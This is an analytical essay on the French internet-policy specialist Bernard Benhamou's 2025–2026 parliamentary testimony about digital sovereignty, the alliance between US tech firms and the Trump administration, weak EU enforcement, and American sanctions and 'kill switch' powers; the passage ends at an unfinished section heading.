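# Bernard Benhamou on the alliance between Silicon Valley and the Trump administration

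## Who Benhamou is and what he means by digital sovereignty

Bernard Benhamou is a French specialist in internet policy, a former government adviser, and secretary general of the Institut de la souveraineté numérique (Institute for Digital Sovereignty), a non-profit association he helped create in 2015. He works on digital sovereignty, the ability of a state, or of Europe, to decide for itself about the technologies, data and networks it depends on. By 2026 he was broadly arguing that the US government wants a weaker Europe and now backs large American technology companies, that European digital laws cannot withstand the two together, and that Europe therefore needs technology companies of its own. He made this case under oath on 2 April 2026, before an inquiry of the lower house of the French parliament into the country's digital dependence. The Assemblée nationale published the transcript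 as *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Bernard Benhamou* (2026).

Benhamou came to digital sovereignty through public administration. According to his biography in Atlantico's *Open weights vs sécurité* (2026), he advised the French delegation at the United Nations summit on the information society from 2003 to 2006. From 2007 to 2013 he was interministerial delegate for internet uses, a post attached to the ministries for research and the digital economy. In that role he founded Proxima Mobile, a portal of mobile services for citizens, and in 2008 he coordinated the first European ministerial conference on the Internet of Things (everyday objects connected to a network). He also teaches internet governance at the Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne.

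Benhamou is open about not being a neutral observer. In a 2022 interview with souveraine.tech, *Il est temps de concevoir les prochaines générations de technologies clés*, he called himself an activist on these questions rather than a witness. Several of his claims rest on private remarks by officials and former colleagues. His years in the negotiations make it plausible that he heard such remarks, but outsiders cannot check them.

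### The 2006 article

The UN summit met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. De La Coste (2006) noted in *The International Governance of Internet* that it drew more members of "civil society" than any earlier UN summit. It also made the running of the internet a political question. Benhamou's best-known text came out of the work on the summit. He wrote it with Laurent Sorbier, who had advised Prime Minister Jean-Pierre Raffarin on the information society, and the journal *Politique étrangère* published it in autumn 2006.

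In *Sovereignty and Digital Networks*, Benhamou and Sorbier (2006) used the management of domain names as their example. The domain name system is the directory that turns a web address into the location of a machine. The United States controlled it, and whoever runs the top of the directory can in principle make a whole country's addresses unreachable. This seemingly technical role therefore gives power over other states. Benhamou and Sorbier contrasted this control with three principles that the European Union was trying to save: interoperability (different systems can exchange data), accessibility (anyone can get onto the network) and neutrality (operators treat all traffic alike). They argued that an agreement on governing the network should respect those principles and democracy.

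Twenty years later, Benhamou read the article's last lines to the inquiry. In them, he and Sorbier argued that states carry out more and more of their essential functions over the network, so the network takes on the shape of the state. They concluded that the instruments of sovereignty "will soon become inseparable from the tools of technological power". They added that a democratic project must underlie these technologies, and called this the only question that counts.

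The first half of that argument has held up well. A ministry that keeps its files on someone else's servers depends on that supplier in a way that a ministry with paper files did not. But the argument doesn't settle how much of the technology a state has to own. A government can depend on a foreign supplier and still be sovereign in any useful sense if the supplier reliably obeys its law. Much of what Benhamou has argued since amounts to saying that foreign suppliers do not reliably do this.

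He also told the inquiry that these lines contain the first known occurrence of the term "souveraineté numérique". This is his own claim, and it concerns the French phrase, not the idea. Couture, Toupin and Borbach, in *Sovereign AI, the fragmented internet, data crawlers*, trace the idea through activist and Indigenous movements as well as states, each of which has used it for its own purposes. So he may well have coined the phrase without settling its meaning.

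### What the term came to cover

The idea spread slowly, and Julien Nocetti, who wrote the introduction to *La souveraineté numérique* (Annales des Mines, 2023), dates its rise to 2013, when former US National Security Agency contractor Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance online. At the time, Benhamou still focused on rules and trust. In *Internet Governance after Snowden* (2014), he expected that states would have to limit their own surveillance voluntarily for people to keep trusting the network, and he wanted designers to build in standards that let citizens keep a check on what data is available.

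The Institute followed a year later. It brings together academics and entrepreneurs and publishes reports and a journal, the *Cahiers*. In the first issue, excerpted in UP' Magazine, Benhamou wrote of citizens, not governments, exercising sovereignty over infrastructure and technology. His fullest definition of digital sovereignty, in Watching America's *Digital Sovereignty*, is the ability to master technologies economically, socially and politically, and to choose one's own technological path.

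That is broader than the usual academic account. *Digital sovereignty*, an overview in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, describes the concept as an attempt to bring the nation state back into governing digital networks. Benhamou more often applies the term to Europe than to a single nation. In an interview with Annales des Mines (2019), he described himself as a federalist and said he would rather start a common technology policy with a core of willing countries than wait for all 27 EU members.

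At an earlier parliamentary hearing, Benhamou said that European firms should process Europeans' data in Europe, and that a European firm is one with its headquarters there (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Bernard Benhamou*, 2020). A Microsoft data centre in Europe fails this fairly strict test because Microsoft is still subject to American law.

### How dependent Europe is

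By that test Europe does badly. Benhamou gave the 2026 inquiry three figures:

- More than 80% of the technologies that Europeans use come from outside Europe. He credited this to the report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank.
- Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 72% of the European cloud market. These are the "hyperscalers", the very large companies that rent out computing power and storage over the internet.
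- Only four of the world's top fifty technology companies are European.

He named no source for the second and third figures. The three also measure different things. The 80% covers everything non-European, including Asian hardware as well as American software, so it doesn't show how much of the dependence is on the United States. The cloud figure bears most directly on American power, but it depends on how the market is defined. At the same hearing, the deputy Nicolas Bonnet repeated the number as 72% of the market "of hyperscalers", which is a different market. The top-fifty count depends on an unnamed ranking and measures the size of Europe's firms, not what Europeans use.

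I would not lean on the exact percentages, then, though the direction is hard to dispute.

The French state has only begun to measure the problem. In April 2025 the minister for AI and digital affairs gave the Conseil général de l'économie three months to prepare an observatory of digital sovereignty to assess critical dependencies objectively. The Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan then scheduled a national questionnaire for January and February 2026 on the use of non-European tools, with first results due that spring.

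### Laws without an industry

Europe's main answer to this dependence has been legislation. Four European laws and one American one recur in Benhamou's argument:

- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, sets the conditions under which organisations may collect and use personal data.
- The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online platforms handle illegal content and systemic risks. Benhamou's shorthand for it, a law on hate speech, covers only part of this.
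- The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts the conduct of dominant platforms towards their users and competitors.
- The AI Act, of 2024, sets duties for AI systems according to their risk and bans some uses.
- The CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, lets American authorities demand data that American providers hold, even when they store it abroad.

Benhamou has never opposed the European laws. In 2019 he called the GDPR a first phase because its drafters wrote it before connected speakers, cars and homes became common. He wanted users to have a right to disconnect any device. The Institute returned to connected devices in *Internet des objets & souveraineté numérique* (Benhamou, 2021), a report with Afnic, the body that manages France's .fr addresses. In 2022 he welcomed the DSA and the DMA as useful to a European "third way", his name for a model of technology that is neither American nor Chinese.

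Benhamou told the Assemblée nationale in 2020 that antitrust cases, taxes and regulation would all fail without a strong European industry. He said much the same in 2026, so this part of his argument is not a response to Trump's second term. His own evidence suggests that the claim is somewhat too strong. At the 2020 hearing he pointed out that many countries had copied the GDPR and that even China had drawn on it. He also recalled that the EU's Court of Justice had struck down agreements on sending Europeans' data to the United States in 2015 and 2020. Europe did all this without a Google of its own, though he can fairly say that the American companies kept their position throughout.

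He mostly blamed European competition policy for that. Regulators had long judged a merger harmful if consumers would pay more. He told Annales des Mines that this test worked for telephone lines but fails when a service is free to the user. The paying customers of Google and Facebook are advertisers, and a merger can concentrate data and stifle new rivals without raising any price that consumers see. He usually contrasts two American deals. In the early 2000s the European Commission blocked General Electric's merger with Honeywell, which would have created a near-monopoly in aircraft turbines. Later it let Facebook buy WhatsApp. Tommaso Valletti, the Commission's chief competition economist, said Facebook had misled it. Benhamou wanted interim measures to stop such mergers before the companies' lawyers had exhausted every appeal.

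The contrast supports his point about the price test better than his point about sovereignty. If the Commission had blocked the purchase, WhatsApp would have remained a separate company, but still an American one. By 2022 his position had become more radical. He told souveraine.tech that Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, thought only about competition inside Europe, whereas Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, understood that the aim was to have firms able to match the American and Chinese ones. On this view, competition policy should serve an industrial goal, which is much more contentious than updating the price test.

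In the same interview, he described dependence on the American cloud as a self-fulfilling prophecy. He argued that the companies spend on research what they do not pay in European taxes, their services improve, and public bodies then choose them because they are better. His recurring example is the Health Data Hub, the French platform for medical data, which the state placed on Microsoft's cloud. He conceded that Amazon's and Microsoft's range of functions took years to develop. He thought it absurd to try to build a European Google and wanted Europe to pick markets that nobody yet dominated.

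### The United States before Trump's return

Benhamou was already describing American pressure on Europe in 2020. He recalled State Department officials telling European negotiators that they had no industry and could only slow the Americans down with legal action. He attributed a similar 2015 remark to Barack Obama, so he did not see the attitude as unique to Trump. He also cited William Barr, attorney general in Trump's first term, who had suggested that the United States and its allies take controlling stakes in Nokia and Ericsson, the two European makers of 5G equipment. Benhamou told the deputies that Europeans had gone from allies to "prey".

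But the motive he described was mainly commercial, and he admired much of what the US government did. He cited its purchasing from small firms and its funding of military research as models. In 2022 he praised Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for seeing that technology giants could no longer be judged on price alone.

Benhamou thought the companies endangered democracy because of their business model, not because of allegiance to any government. In 2020 he argued that YouTube's recommendations favoured extreme videos because such videos keep people watching advertisements, but he was careful to speak of converging interests, not complicity. In 2022 he said that the QAnon conspiracy movement would not have existed without Facebook's targeting algorithms, but he offered no evidence for this.

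Benhamou hardly blamed the Americans for their companies' use of Europe's tax havens. He said in 2022 that no law prevented it and that the companies were "only exploiting our strategic errors".

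## How he describes the alliance between tech leaders and the Trump administration

After Trump returned to office, Benhamou began to describe American tech companies as political partners of the US government. He did so briefly on 5 February 2025, at a parliamentary round table on foreign interference (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 32*, 2025), and more fully in his sworn testimony of April 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 19*, 2026). In that testimony he mentioned the links one at a time, usually while arguing about French purchasing or industrial policy, rather than setting out a theory of the alliance.

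### Thiel, Palantir and Musk

Several of the links involve the investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and Palantir. Palantir sells data-analysis software to armies, police forces and intelligence services. Benhamou told the inquiry that Thiel was one of Vice President J. D. Vance's funders, that Palantir equips every American intelligence service, and that the CIA's investment fund, In-Q-Tel, financed the company's creation. He was arguing that French intelligence should not treat Palantir as a neutral supplier.

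Thiel's money helped Vance win a Senate seat in 2022. The CIA invested in Palantir through its venture fund, In-Q-Tel, some twenty years ago, under George W. Bush, and Thiel also put in his own money. The CIA's investment isn't evidence of an alliance with Trump, though it does show that Palantir and the security agencies were close long before him.

The deputy Nicolas Bonnet objected that Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mainly software developers, not industrial firms. Benhamou replied that they also run huge infrastructure, and that their goal, as Thiel theorises it, is monopoly. Thiel defends monopoly most fully in his 2014 book *Zero to One*, where he argues that a company without competitors is free to plan for the long term. But this is one investor's advice to founders, and it isn't much evidence of what Google or Microsoft intend. Their market shares would have supported Benhamou's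 point better.

The first of Benhamou's two claims about Elon Musk was that Tesla would no longer exist if SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had not passed it money from NASA contracts when Tesla was close to bankruptcy. Benhamou said the money moved through a holding company, but he gave no source, and Tesla and SpaceX were separate companies that Musk ran. I would treat the claim as unproven.

The broader point about public contracts is much better supported. In a Verfassungsblog (2026) interview, the interviewee uses the term "state symbiosis" for Musk's habit of partnering with the state and using its resources, and traces the habit back to the 1990s. SpaceX carried out 95% of American orbital launches in 2025. At that level, the company and the government depend on each other, because the government has few other ways of reaching orbit.

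Benhamou's second claim was that Musk wants the European Union to end. This is fair, since Musk wrote in December 2025 that the EU should be abolished. At the 2025 round table, Benhamou had already called him a "Bannon 3.0" with colossal resources, after Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist who tried to unite Europe's nationalist parties. He also pointed to the slogan "Make Europe Great Again", which in his view made Europe an explicit target.

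The historian David Colon, who spoke at the same session, noted that Musk had attacked the Canadian, Irish, British and German governments but not the Chinese or Russian ones. He put this down to Musk's business interests. If Colon is right, Musk is pursuing his own interests, which only sometimes coincide with the administration's.

### A whole executive behind the companies

Benhamou made his central claim when Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked how he could be sure that a large European technology company would not become another monopolist, with the same lobbying and the same hold over its customers. He conceded that it might well behave just as badly, including by avoiding tax. But he said that American companies have the support of "an entire executive whose vocation is to weaken us", and that a European giant would not have a State Department "on steroids" behind it.

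He concluded that Europe could contain a European monopolist, but that its only options against American or Chinese companies were an outright ban or a forced separation like the one the United States had imposed on TikTok.

This goes well beyond the converging interests he had spoken of in 2020. It is also the part of his argument that makes a company's nationality matter, since without it a European Google would be no different from the American one. But Benhamou did not separate the claim that the US government supports the companies from the claim that it does so to weaken Europe. The two need separate evidence, because a government can fight hard for its exporters without wanting to harm their customers.

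The word "entire" is too strong even for the first claim, which covers only the executive branch. American courts and states were doing some of what Benhamou wanted from the European Union. At the same hearing, he praised recent legal action in California and New Mexico against the platforms' algorithms and urged Europe to learn from it.

### His own vocabulary

Benhamou did not use the words "oligarchy" or "techno-authoritarianism" at either hearing. Colon used "techno-oligarchs" at the round table, and others have freely used similar labels. Joe Biden warned as he left office that an oligarchy was taking shape in America. Contretemps considered the warning too late, since the very rich had long given the US political system an oligarchic character. *L'avenir du technofascisme* (Hadjadji and Tesquet, 2026) uses a harsher term, "technofascism", in its title. In Agenda Pública, the writer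 Giuliano da Empoli described a transition to "post-liberal democracy" or "techno-algorithmic governance".

Benhamou used the phrase "an illiberal regime, American-style". "Illiberal" usually describes a government that wins elections but weakens courts, the press and other checks on its power. In his view, the third way should avoid both this kind of regime and Chinese mass surveillance. He also feared that a health insurance system run by Google or Apple would end in the "conditioning" of individuals. That comes close to techno-authoritarianism, the use of digital technology to govern with few democratic limits.

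"Oligarchy" describes Benhamou's account less well. In an oligarchy, a few rich owners rule or decisively influence those who do. In his account, the government has its own aims, and the State Department applies much of the pressure.

Benhamou attributed a "libertarian" ideology to Thiel, which is hard to reconcile with his own evidence. Libertarians want a small state, yet his examples are companies that grew on CIA investment and NASA contracts. The Verfassungsblog interviewee makes the same objection about Musk, who resists regulation but does not want to shrink the state. The label describes these men's attitude to regulation better than their attitude to public money. Pajot (2025), writing for the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), nevertheless thought a shift into a "techno-libertarian" era was already under way.

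### Money, appointments and AI policy

The public record supports the idea of an alliance, though a lopsided one. According to EUISS (2025), the EU's institute for security studies, technology companies gave nearly $268 million to Trump's 2024 campaign, and Musk alone gave more than $240 million. If the total includes Musk's money, he provided most of it, and everyone else combined gave less than $28 million.

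The other tech leaders mostly came over to Trump after the election. EUISS reports that Musk, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Tim Cook of Apple, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Alphabet each gave $1 million to the inauguration in January 2025. Several of them sat in front of Trump's future cabinet at the ceremony. A million dollars is a trivial sum for these men, so the donations look more like a precaution than a sign of conviction.

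Musk then led a drive to cut the federal government, and Trump made the investor David Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Durand Folco, who argues that technology elites turned to the far right in 2024 and 2025, lists Sacks's appointment alongside Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI and Oracle for AI infrastructure. Trump announced Stargate at the White House, but companies and investors were to provide the money, so the plan is evidence of political favour more than public subsidy.

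The companies also got much of what they wanted on AI. Benhamou did not discuss American deregulation in his April testimony, which is a surprising gap, because it is some of the best evidence for his case. The main steps were these:

- In January 2025 Trump repealed Biden's 2023 executive order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government.
- In July 2025 the White House published an AI action plan that promised to remove rules slowing the technology down and to promote American AI abroad.
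- In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge AI laws passed by individual states.

Ifri's *Trump II vs Digital Governance* identifies three justifications for the wider deregulation of technology: that rules stifle innovation, that China is a threat, and that regulation leads to censorship. All three are older than Trump's second term. The study names Trump and Vance as leaders of the effort, with Vance especially active. This gives some weight to Benhamou's point about who funded Vance, but it doesn't show that Thiel's money bought the policy, since Vance may simply agree with Thiel.

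By the summer of 2026 "deregulation" no longer described all of federal policy. In June Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models were banned. At the end of that month *IA : après les restrictions de modèles* (Atlantico, 2026), a piece featuring Benhamou, ran under a headline that described authorisations depending on the customer's identity as arbitrariness "made in Washington". Editors usually write headlines, so the phrase may not be his. It still describes a different kind of policy, in which the government drops general rules but keeps the power to decide case by case, so a company can do well only while it stays in favour.

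### Why the tech leaders moved

Benhamou said little about why the companies' leaders went over to Trump. In Le Monde's *Pour la Silicon Valley, «Trump est vu comme une opportunité»* (2025), the sociologist Olivier Alexandre says they saw an opportunity and had fallen out with the Democrats, especially under Biden. EUISS also describes growing frustration that led them away from the party. In *Les nouveaux conseillers du prince*, El Hilali (2025) lists blackmail as a possible motive, alongside conviction and opportunism. Fear of what Trump might do to a hostile company would explain a late donation at least as well as enthusiasm would.

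Hadjadji and Tesquet think that reactionaries and technologists share enemies rather than principles. These enemies include democratic institutions, international law and multilateralism. This is closer to Benhamou's view, since the EU is a multilateral institution that writes many laws. The lack of shared principles also suggests that the partners might disagree as soon as they have to build something.

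If these explanations are right, opportunists should drift away when supporting Trump starts to hurt them or a friendlier government takes office, while people who share common enemies with him should stay longer. The evidence so far favours opportunism for most of the chief executives. Thiel is the clearest exception, since he backed Trump in 2016, when doing so was unpopular in Silicon Valley. Musk broke publicly with Trump in June 2025, within days of leaving his government role, and by that October EUISS pointed to signs that the early goodwill was ending.

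On 10 March 2026, a speaker at the same Assemblée nationale inquiry gave a longer history in which Trump matters less. The speaker said that after the Cold War the United States redirected military investment towards technology, particularly in Silicon Valley, and helped its companies grow without national or international obstacles. According to the speaker, this policy lasted through Trump's first term and until at least the end of Biden's, but the situation had become "a little more complicated" since Trump's re-election.

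At the 2025 round table, Benhamou cited the economist Mariana Mazzucato's argument that federal money, much of it military, had funded every key technology in the iPhone. Government support for tech companies is therefore not new, and he can't use it to show that Trump changed the relationship. His case depends on two things that could be new, the purpose of the support and the administration's readiness to use Europe's dependence as a threat.

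### When the government turns on a company

The executive's fight with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in early 2026 suggests that it does not simply stand behind the companies. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors.

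Benhamou mentioned this dispute in April but misidentified one of the parties. He said these two uses had set Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, against his "former employer", which would be OpenAI, the company Amodei left in 2020. The dispute was with the Pentagon, Anthropic's customer. Benhamou may have confused the two because OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the height of the dispute.

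The mistake changes what the example shows. A quarrel between Amodei and OpenAI would be about the ethics of two companies, but in the real dispute the US government punished a company for keeping limits on surveillance and weapons. This supports Benhamou's description of the regime as illiberal. It also counts against the idea that the executive branch backs the technology industry, since it was trying to overrule one of the industry's leading firms.

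The June ban on Anthropic's models also suggested that Silicon Valley was not sovereign, a lesson that FW.MEDIA's *Le jour où la Silicon Valley a compris qu'elle n'était pas souveraine* (2026) states in its title.

In July 2026 Nvidia, Palantir and other companies appealed against restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This is weaker evidence, because companies lobby friendly governments all the time. But Benhamou placed Palantir closer to the American state than any other company, and even Palantir could not be sure of the outcome.

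The alliance is still real, but it looks more like patronage than partnership, because the government favours companies that are useful to it and can punish those that refuse. This is arguably worse for European customers than the arrangement Benhamou described, because even a well-meaning supplier may be unable to keep its promises.

### Three empires

Benhamou told the April inquiry that, for the first time in its history, Europe was the target of three empires, China, Russia and the United States, and that all three aimed to weaken it politically and democratically.

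He had used the image more cautiously in February 2025, barely two weeks after the inauguration, when he said that without massive investment Europe risked becoming a citadel besieged by the three. He also said that all three had an interest in destabilising democracies. By 2026 he was describing the siege as a fact and the destabilisation of democracies as their common objective.

He connected the idea to a report on AI and human rights in Europe that his Institute prepared with IDFRights, the institute of former MEP Jean-Marie Cavada. *JM Cavada and B Benhamou* (Szczepanski, 2025) describes the report as an attempt to inform both regulation and a European industrial policy for AI. A summary by BeTomorrow, a firm that contributed to the report, stresses surveillance, the manipulation of opinion and dependence on foreign technology (*A strategic report for democratic, transparent, and sovereign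 governance of artificial intelligence*). Benhamou told the inquiry that the report also recalls the "sinister period" in which three empires are targeting Europe.

The claim is easiest to accept for Russia. At the 2025 round table, Colon called the Kremlin the priority threat because of the intensity and effects of its interference, which he tied to European support for Ukraine. Listing three empires side by side loses that ranking and makes them sound more united than they are. Each can gain from a weaker Europe without sharing a plan with the others, and the United States forced TikTok's separation from its Chinese owner because it regards China as an adversary.

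Chatelain agreed about the three empires but added that some Europeans might also want to weaken the Union from inside. Benhamou had made a similar point in 2025, when he called Hungary a flagrant example of a member state acting for foreign interests.

Intent is hard to show in the case of the United States. In April Benhamou pointed out that NATO's existence had come into question only the day before. He presented this as a sign of how volatile the transatlantic relationship had become, but volatility doesn't establish a settled aim. Velliet (2026), the French edition of the Ifri study, provides better evidence. It quotes the administration's goal of "cultivating resistance" in Europe and finds the administration working through far-right politicians, companies and campaign groups there. The administration would presumably call this helping Europe, but it is hard to see it as anything other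 than an attempt to weaken the EU institutions that Benhamou wants to strengthen.

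## How American power weakens European digital rules, in his account

Benhamou explained what he thinks stops EU institutions from enforcing their laws when Chatelain asked whether enforcement was the real problem, since American companies in Europe are already subject to European law. She listed four obstacles: intense lobbying, Ireland's economic dependence on the companies, slow procedures and mild penalties. Benhamou repeated most of these and added a lack of political will in Europe and fear of a kill switch, the American power to cut off chosen foreign users from American digital services. He concluded, in the Assemblée nationale transcript, that "in reality" American companies are not regulated, because no penalty has changed how they operate.

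Several of these obstacles are European. Benhamou blamed Europe for Ireland's position and for the lack of political will, so in his account American pressure falls on a system that was already reluctant. That makes the pressure hard to measure, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a regulator is intimidated or just slow.

### Orders from Washington

Benhamou told the inquiry that former colleagues at the State Department had confided to him that there was an order to block the application of four European laws. He named the GDPR, the DSA, the DMA and the Data Governance Act, which covers companies that broker data. (The transcript calls it the "Digital Governance Act".)

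This claim also comes from one of his private sources, but part of it is documented. In August 2025 Reuters reported on a cable in which the State Department told its embassies in Europe to lobby for amending or repealing the DSA. The cable concerned one law, not four. Washington cannot block an EU law directly, but it can impose consequences for enforcing it.

The Trump administration has mainly used trade to weaken European digital rules. As Le Grand Continent recounts, Trump attacked European VAT and digital taxes as "unfair trade practices" from the start of his term. In February 2025 he extended his tariff threats to foreign fines and regulations that hit American companies. That August he told countries with digital taxes or rules to remove them or face higher tariffs and limits on their purchases of American chips. The House Judiciary Committee also accused the EU, in two reports,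 of using the DSA to censor American platforms.

In December 2025, the administration barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the DSA, from entering the United States, along with four people from groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. The newsletter cafetech, in *Les États-Unis menacent l'Europe sur la régulation du numérique*, called this the first concrete reprisal. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, replied that Brussels would not go back on its rules just because the Americans disliked them.

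Her record mostly bears this out. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for abusing its position in advertising technology. Under pressure during trade talks, it delayed the decision for a few days but then issued it anyway. Trump threatened a trade investigation in response.

Ifri advises the EU to hold firm, because any retreat would damage its credibility and encourage more instability. It also wants the EU to explain that the DSA requires transparency, not censorship, and to avoid appearing to apply the law at its own discretion. This advice assumes that Europe can still choose to enforce its laws, but Benhamou thinks it can't do so for long without large companies of its own.

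### Lobbying and Ireland

Benhamou called the companies' lobbying "ferocious" but gave no example of a rule it had changed. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of European companies' lobbying. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. In November the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules for high-risk systems. American lobbyists wanted much the same thing, but the Commission could have proposed the delay in response to Europeans alone.

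Benhamou said that Europe had given Ireland a privileged status that outgrew its purpose, and that Ireland now returns fines to the technology companies for fear that they will leave. As far as the public record shows, his claim about Ireland is wrong.

Two real episodes resemble this. In 2016 the Commission ordered Ireland to recover €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, and Ireland fought the order alongside Apple until the EU's Court of Justice ruled against them in 2024. But the money was tax, not a fine, and Ireland eventually kept it. The Irish data protection authority has also imposed billions of euros in GDPR fines but collected very little because the companies appeal. Companies may not worry much about fines that are held up in court, but nobody has refunded these fines.

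Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its European base takes charge, and for Meta, Google and Apple that country is Ireland. The Commission itself enforces the DMA and the largest platforms' main duties under the DSA. Irish reluctance therefore helps explain the GDPR's record, but not much about the two newer laws.

### The record of fines

Slow procedures are much easier to document. An earlier report from the Assemblée nationale complained that the Commission had opened investigations under the DSA and the DMA but had not yet punished anyone, and that it was reluctant to use interim measures. The first fines came in 2025:

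- **Apple, April 2025:** €500 million under the DMA, for preventing app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside the App Store.
- **Meta, April 2025:** €200 million under the DMA, for making Facebook and Instagram users either pay or accept personalised advertising.
- **X, December 2025:** €120 million under the DSA, for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data.

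The much larger Google fine does not belong on this list, because the Commission imposed it under ordinary competition law.

Benhamou said that the heaviest penalties in the DMA and DSA, which are based on worldwide turnover, had "never" been applied. The DMA allows fines of up to 10% of turnover, or 20% for repeat offences, and the DSA allows up to 6%. These are maximums, so the Commission can lawfully fine a company far less. Apple and Meta each paid less than 0.2% of their annual turnover, which fits his description well.

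X is private, but outside estimates put its yearly revenue at somewhat under $3 billion, which would make its €120 million fine about 5% of turnover, not far below the ceiling. The Commission said it based the amount on the nature, gravity and duration of the breaches. So Benhamou was right about the 2025 fines on the two giants but arguably wrong about X, though the fine is small for an owner as rich as Musk.

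He also claims that no penalty has influenced how the companies operate, which is too strong. Apple rewrote its App Store terms for the EU two months after its fine. Meta agreed to offer Europeans a version with less personalised advertising from January 2026. The Commission had threatened both with recurring penalties if they did not comply, and I suspect this threat influenced them more than the fines did.

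But neither change touched the companies' basic business model, which is what Benhamou mainly objects to. He told the inquiry that the Commission had mostly punished abuses of a dominant position, whereas a recent case against Meta in New Mexico targeted the algorithm. He said the court held the company responsible for what its algorithm amplified and for deliberately trying to addict users, and he compared this with the fight against the tobacco industry. When Chatelain pointed out that the sums were well below European fines, Benhamou agreed but thought the precedent was devastating.

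He also complained that Europe had not audited these algorithms, even though European law lets regulators do so. This was a little unfair by April 2026, because two months earlier the Commission had preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA. But a preliminary finding carries no penalty, and Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee he cited, had warned about the risks to minors back in 2021.

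Europe does regulate American companies, but slowly and at a price they can easily afford. American pressure is only one possible reason, since the Commission was already slow before Trump returned to office.

### Cutting off service and reaching data

The last reason Benhamou gave for weak enforcement was the risk of a kill switch, which he said weighed on European governments. He said the threat was more credible because Europe had no companies to replace the American ones.

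The US government has two powers over Europeans who use American services. It can make a company stop serving someone or hand over their data. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, treats these powers separately and argues that Washington cannot promise never to use either against its allies but could set clear rules for both.

The power to cut people off comes mainly from two bodies of law:

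- **Sanctions:** The president can declare a national emergency and forbid Americans to deal with named people, organisations or countries.
- **Export controls:** The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before it shares a technology with foreigners.

In both cases the company closes the accounts because keeping them open would break American law, so having a friendly supplier does not protect the customer.

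American criminal investigators can obtain data under the CLOUD Act if they have a warrant or similar order. Intelligence agencies use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets them compel American providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each target.

In discussing Palantir and the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence service, Benhamou told the inquiry that a confidentiality agreement would not withstand a demand from the US National Security Agency. He also said that data could leave a supposedly closed system through software updates or visits by the supplier's engineers. These are reasonable worries about espionage, but they don't explain why Brussels would hesitate to fine Google.

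A customer that encrypts its files and keeps the only key can stop a provider from reading them, but the provider can still close the account. Storing data in France does not prevent that either, as the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) points out, although it may give France some leverage in negotiations.

European politicians often raise the two powers together. At a press conference on new proposals in June 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology sovereignty, said she wanted to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over critical systems, and she named the CLOUD Act as an obstacle for American suppliers. The introduction to Benhamou's June piece in Atlantico also groups the CLOUD Act, FISA and the kill switch as one American legal arsenal.

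That introduction starts from the Dutch government's decision on 25 May 2026 to block the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, a Dutch cloud provider. According to Jones Day's *Dutch Government Blocks U.S. Acquisition of Cloud Provider* (2026), Solvinity hosts infrastructure for DigiD, the digital identity that Dutch citizens use for tax, pension and medical information. American ownership could have exposed this infrastructure to both powers. But the government stopped the sale under an existing law on telecommunications investment, which counts against the view that Europeans are too frightened to enforce their rules against American companies.

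### The judge at the International Criminal Court

Benhamou gave one example of the kill switch, the case of a magistrate at the International Criminal Court. He did not name the magistrate, but he probably meant the French judge Nicolas Guillou. The United States sanctioned Guillou in August 2025 for his part in the court's warrants against two Israelis, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant, his defence minister until 2024. The court suspects both men of war crimes in Gaza.

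The sanctions are based on an executive order that Trump signed in February 2025. It declared the court's actions against the United States and its allies a national emergency and allowed the government to sanction court officials. Once Guillou was sanctioned, American companies could no longer legally provide him with services. Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal closed his accounts, and Expedia cancelled a hotel booking he had made in France. European banks also became wary of him because they depend on access to the dollar.

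Tamma and Moens (2026) report in *America's tech kill-switch* that Guillou was not wholly surprised to become a target, since the US had already sanctioned some of his colleagues, but that he was shocked by how far the sanctions reached.

The case shows that the US government has this power and can use it against a European judge without first going to court. But Benhamou defined the kill switch as a way of cutting off "certain organisations", and here the US cut off one man, while his court kept its American services. The court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, had earlier lost access to his Microsoft email after the US sanctioned him, but Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped serving the court.

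The sanctions on Guillou also had nothing to do with digital regulation. The administration could presumably have tried something similar against Breton, but it chose a travel ban. A commissioner who saw what happened to Guillou might still plausibly hesitate to sign a large fine, but Benhamou did not point to any decision that someone had dropped for this reason.

The French AI and Digital Council gives an older example. In October 2019 Adobe suspended its services throughout Venezuela to comply with an order from Trump's first administration, and later that month the US government granted it a licence to resume them. This cut-off was broader than Guillou's, but it was short and targeted an adversary of the United States.

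### The cut-off of 12 June 2026

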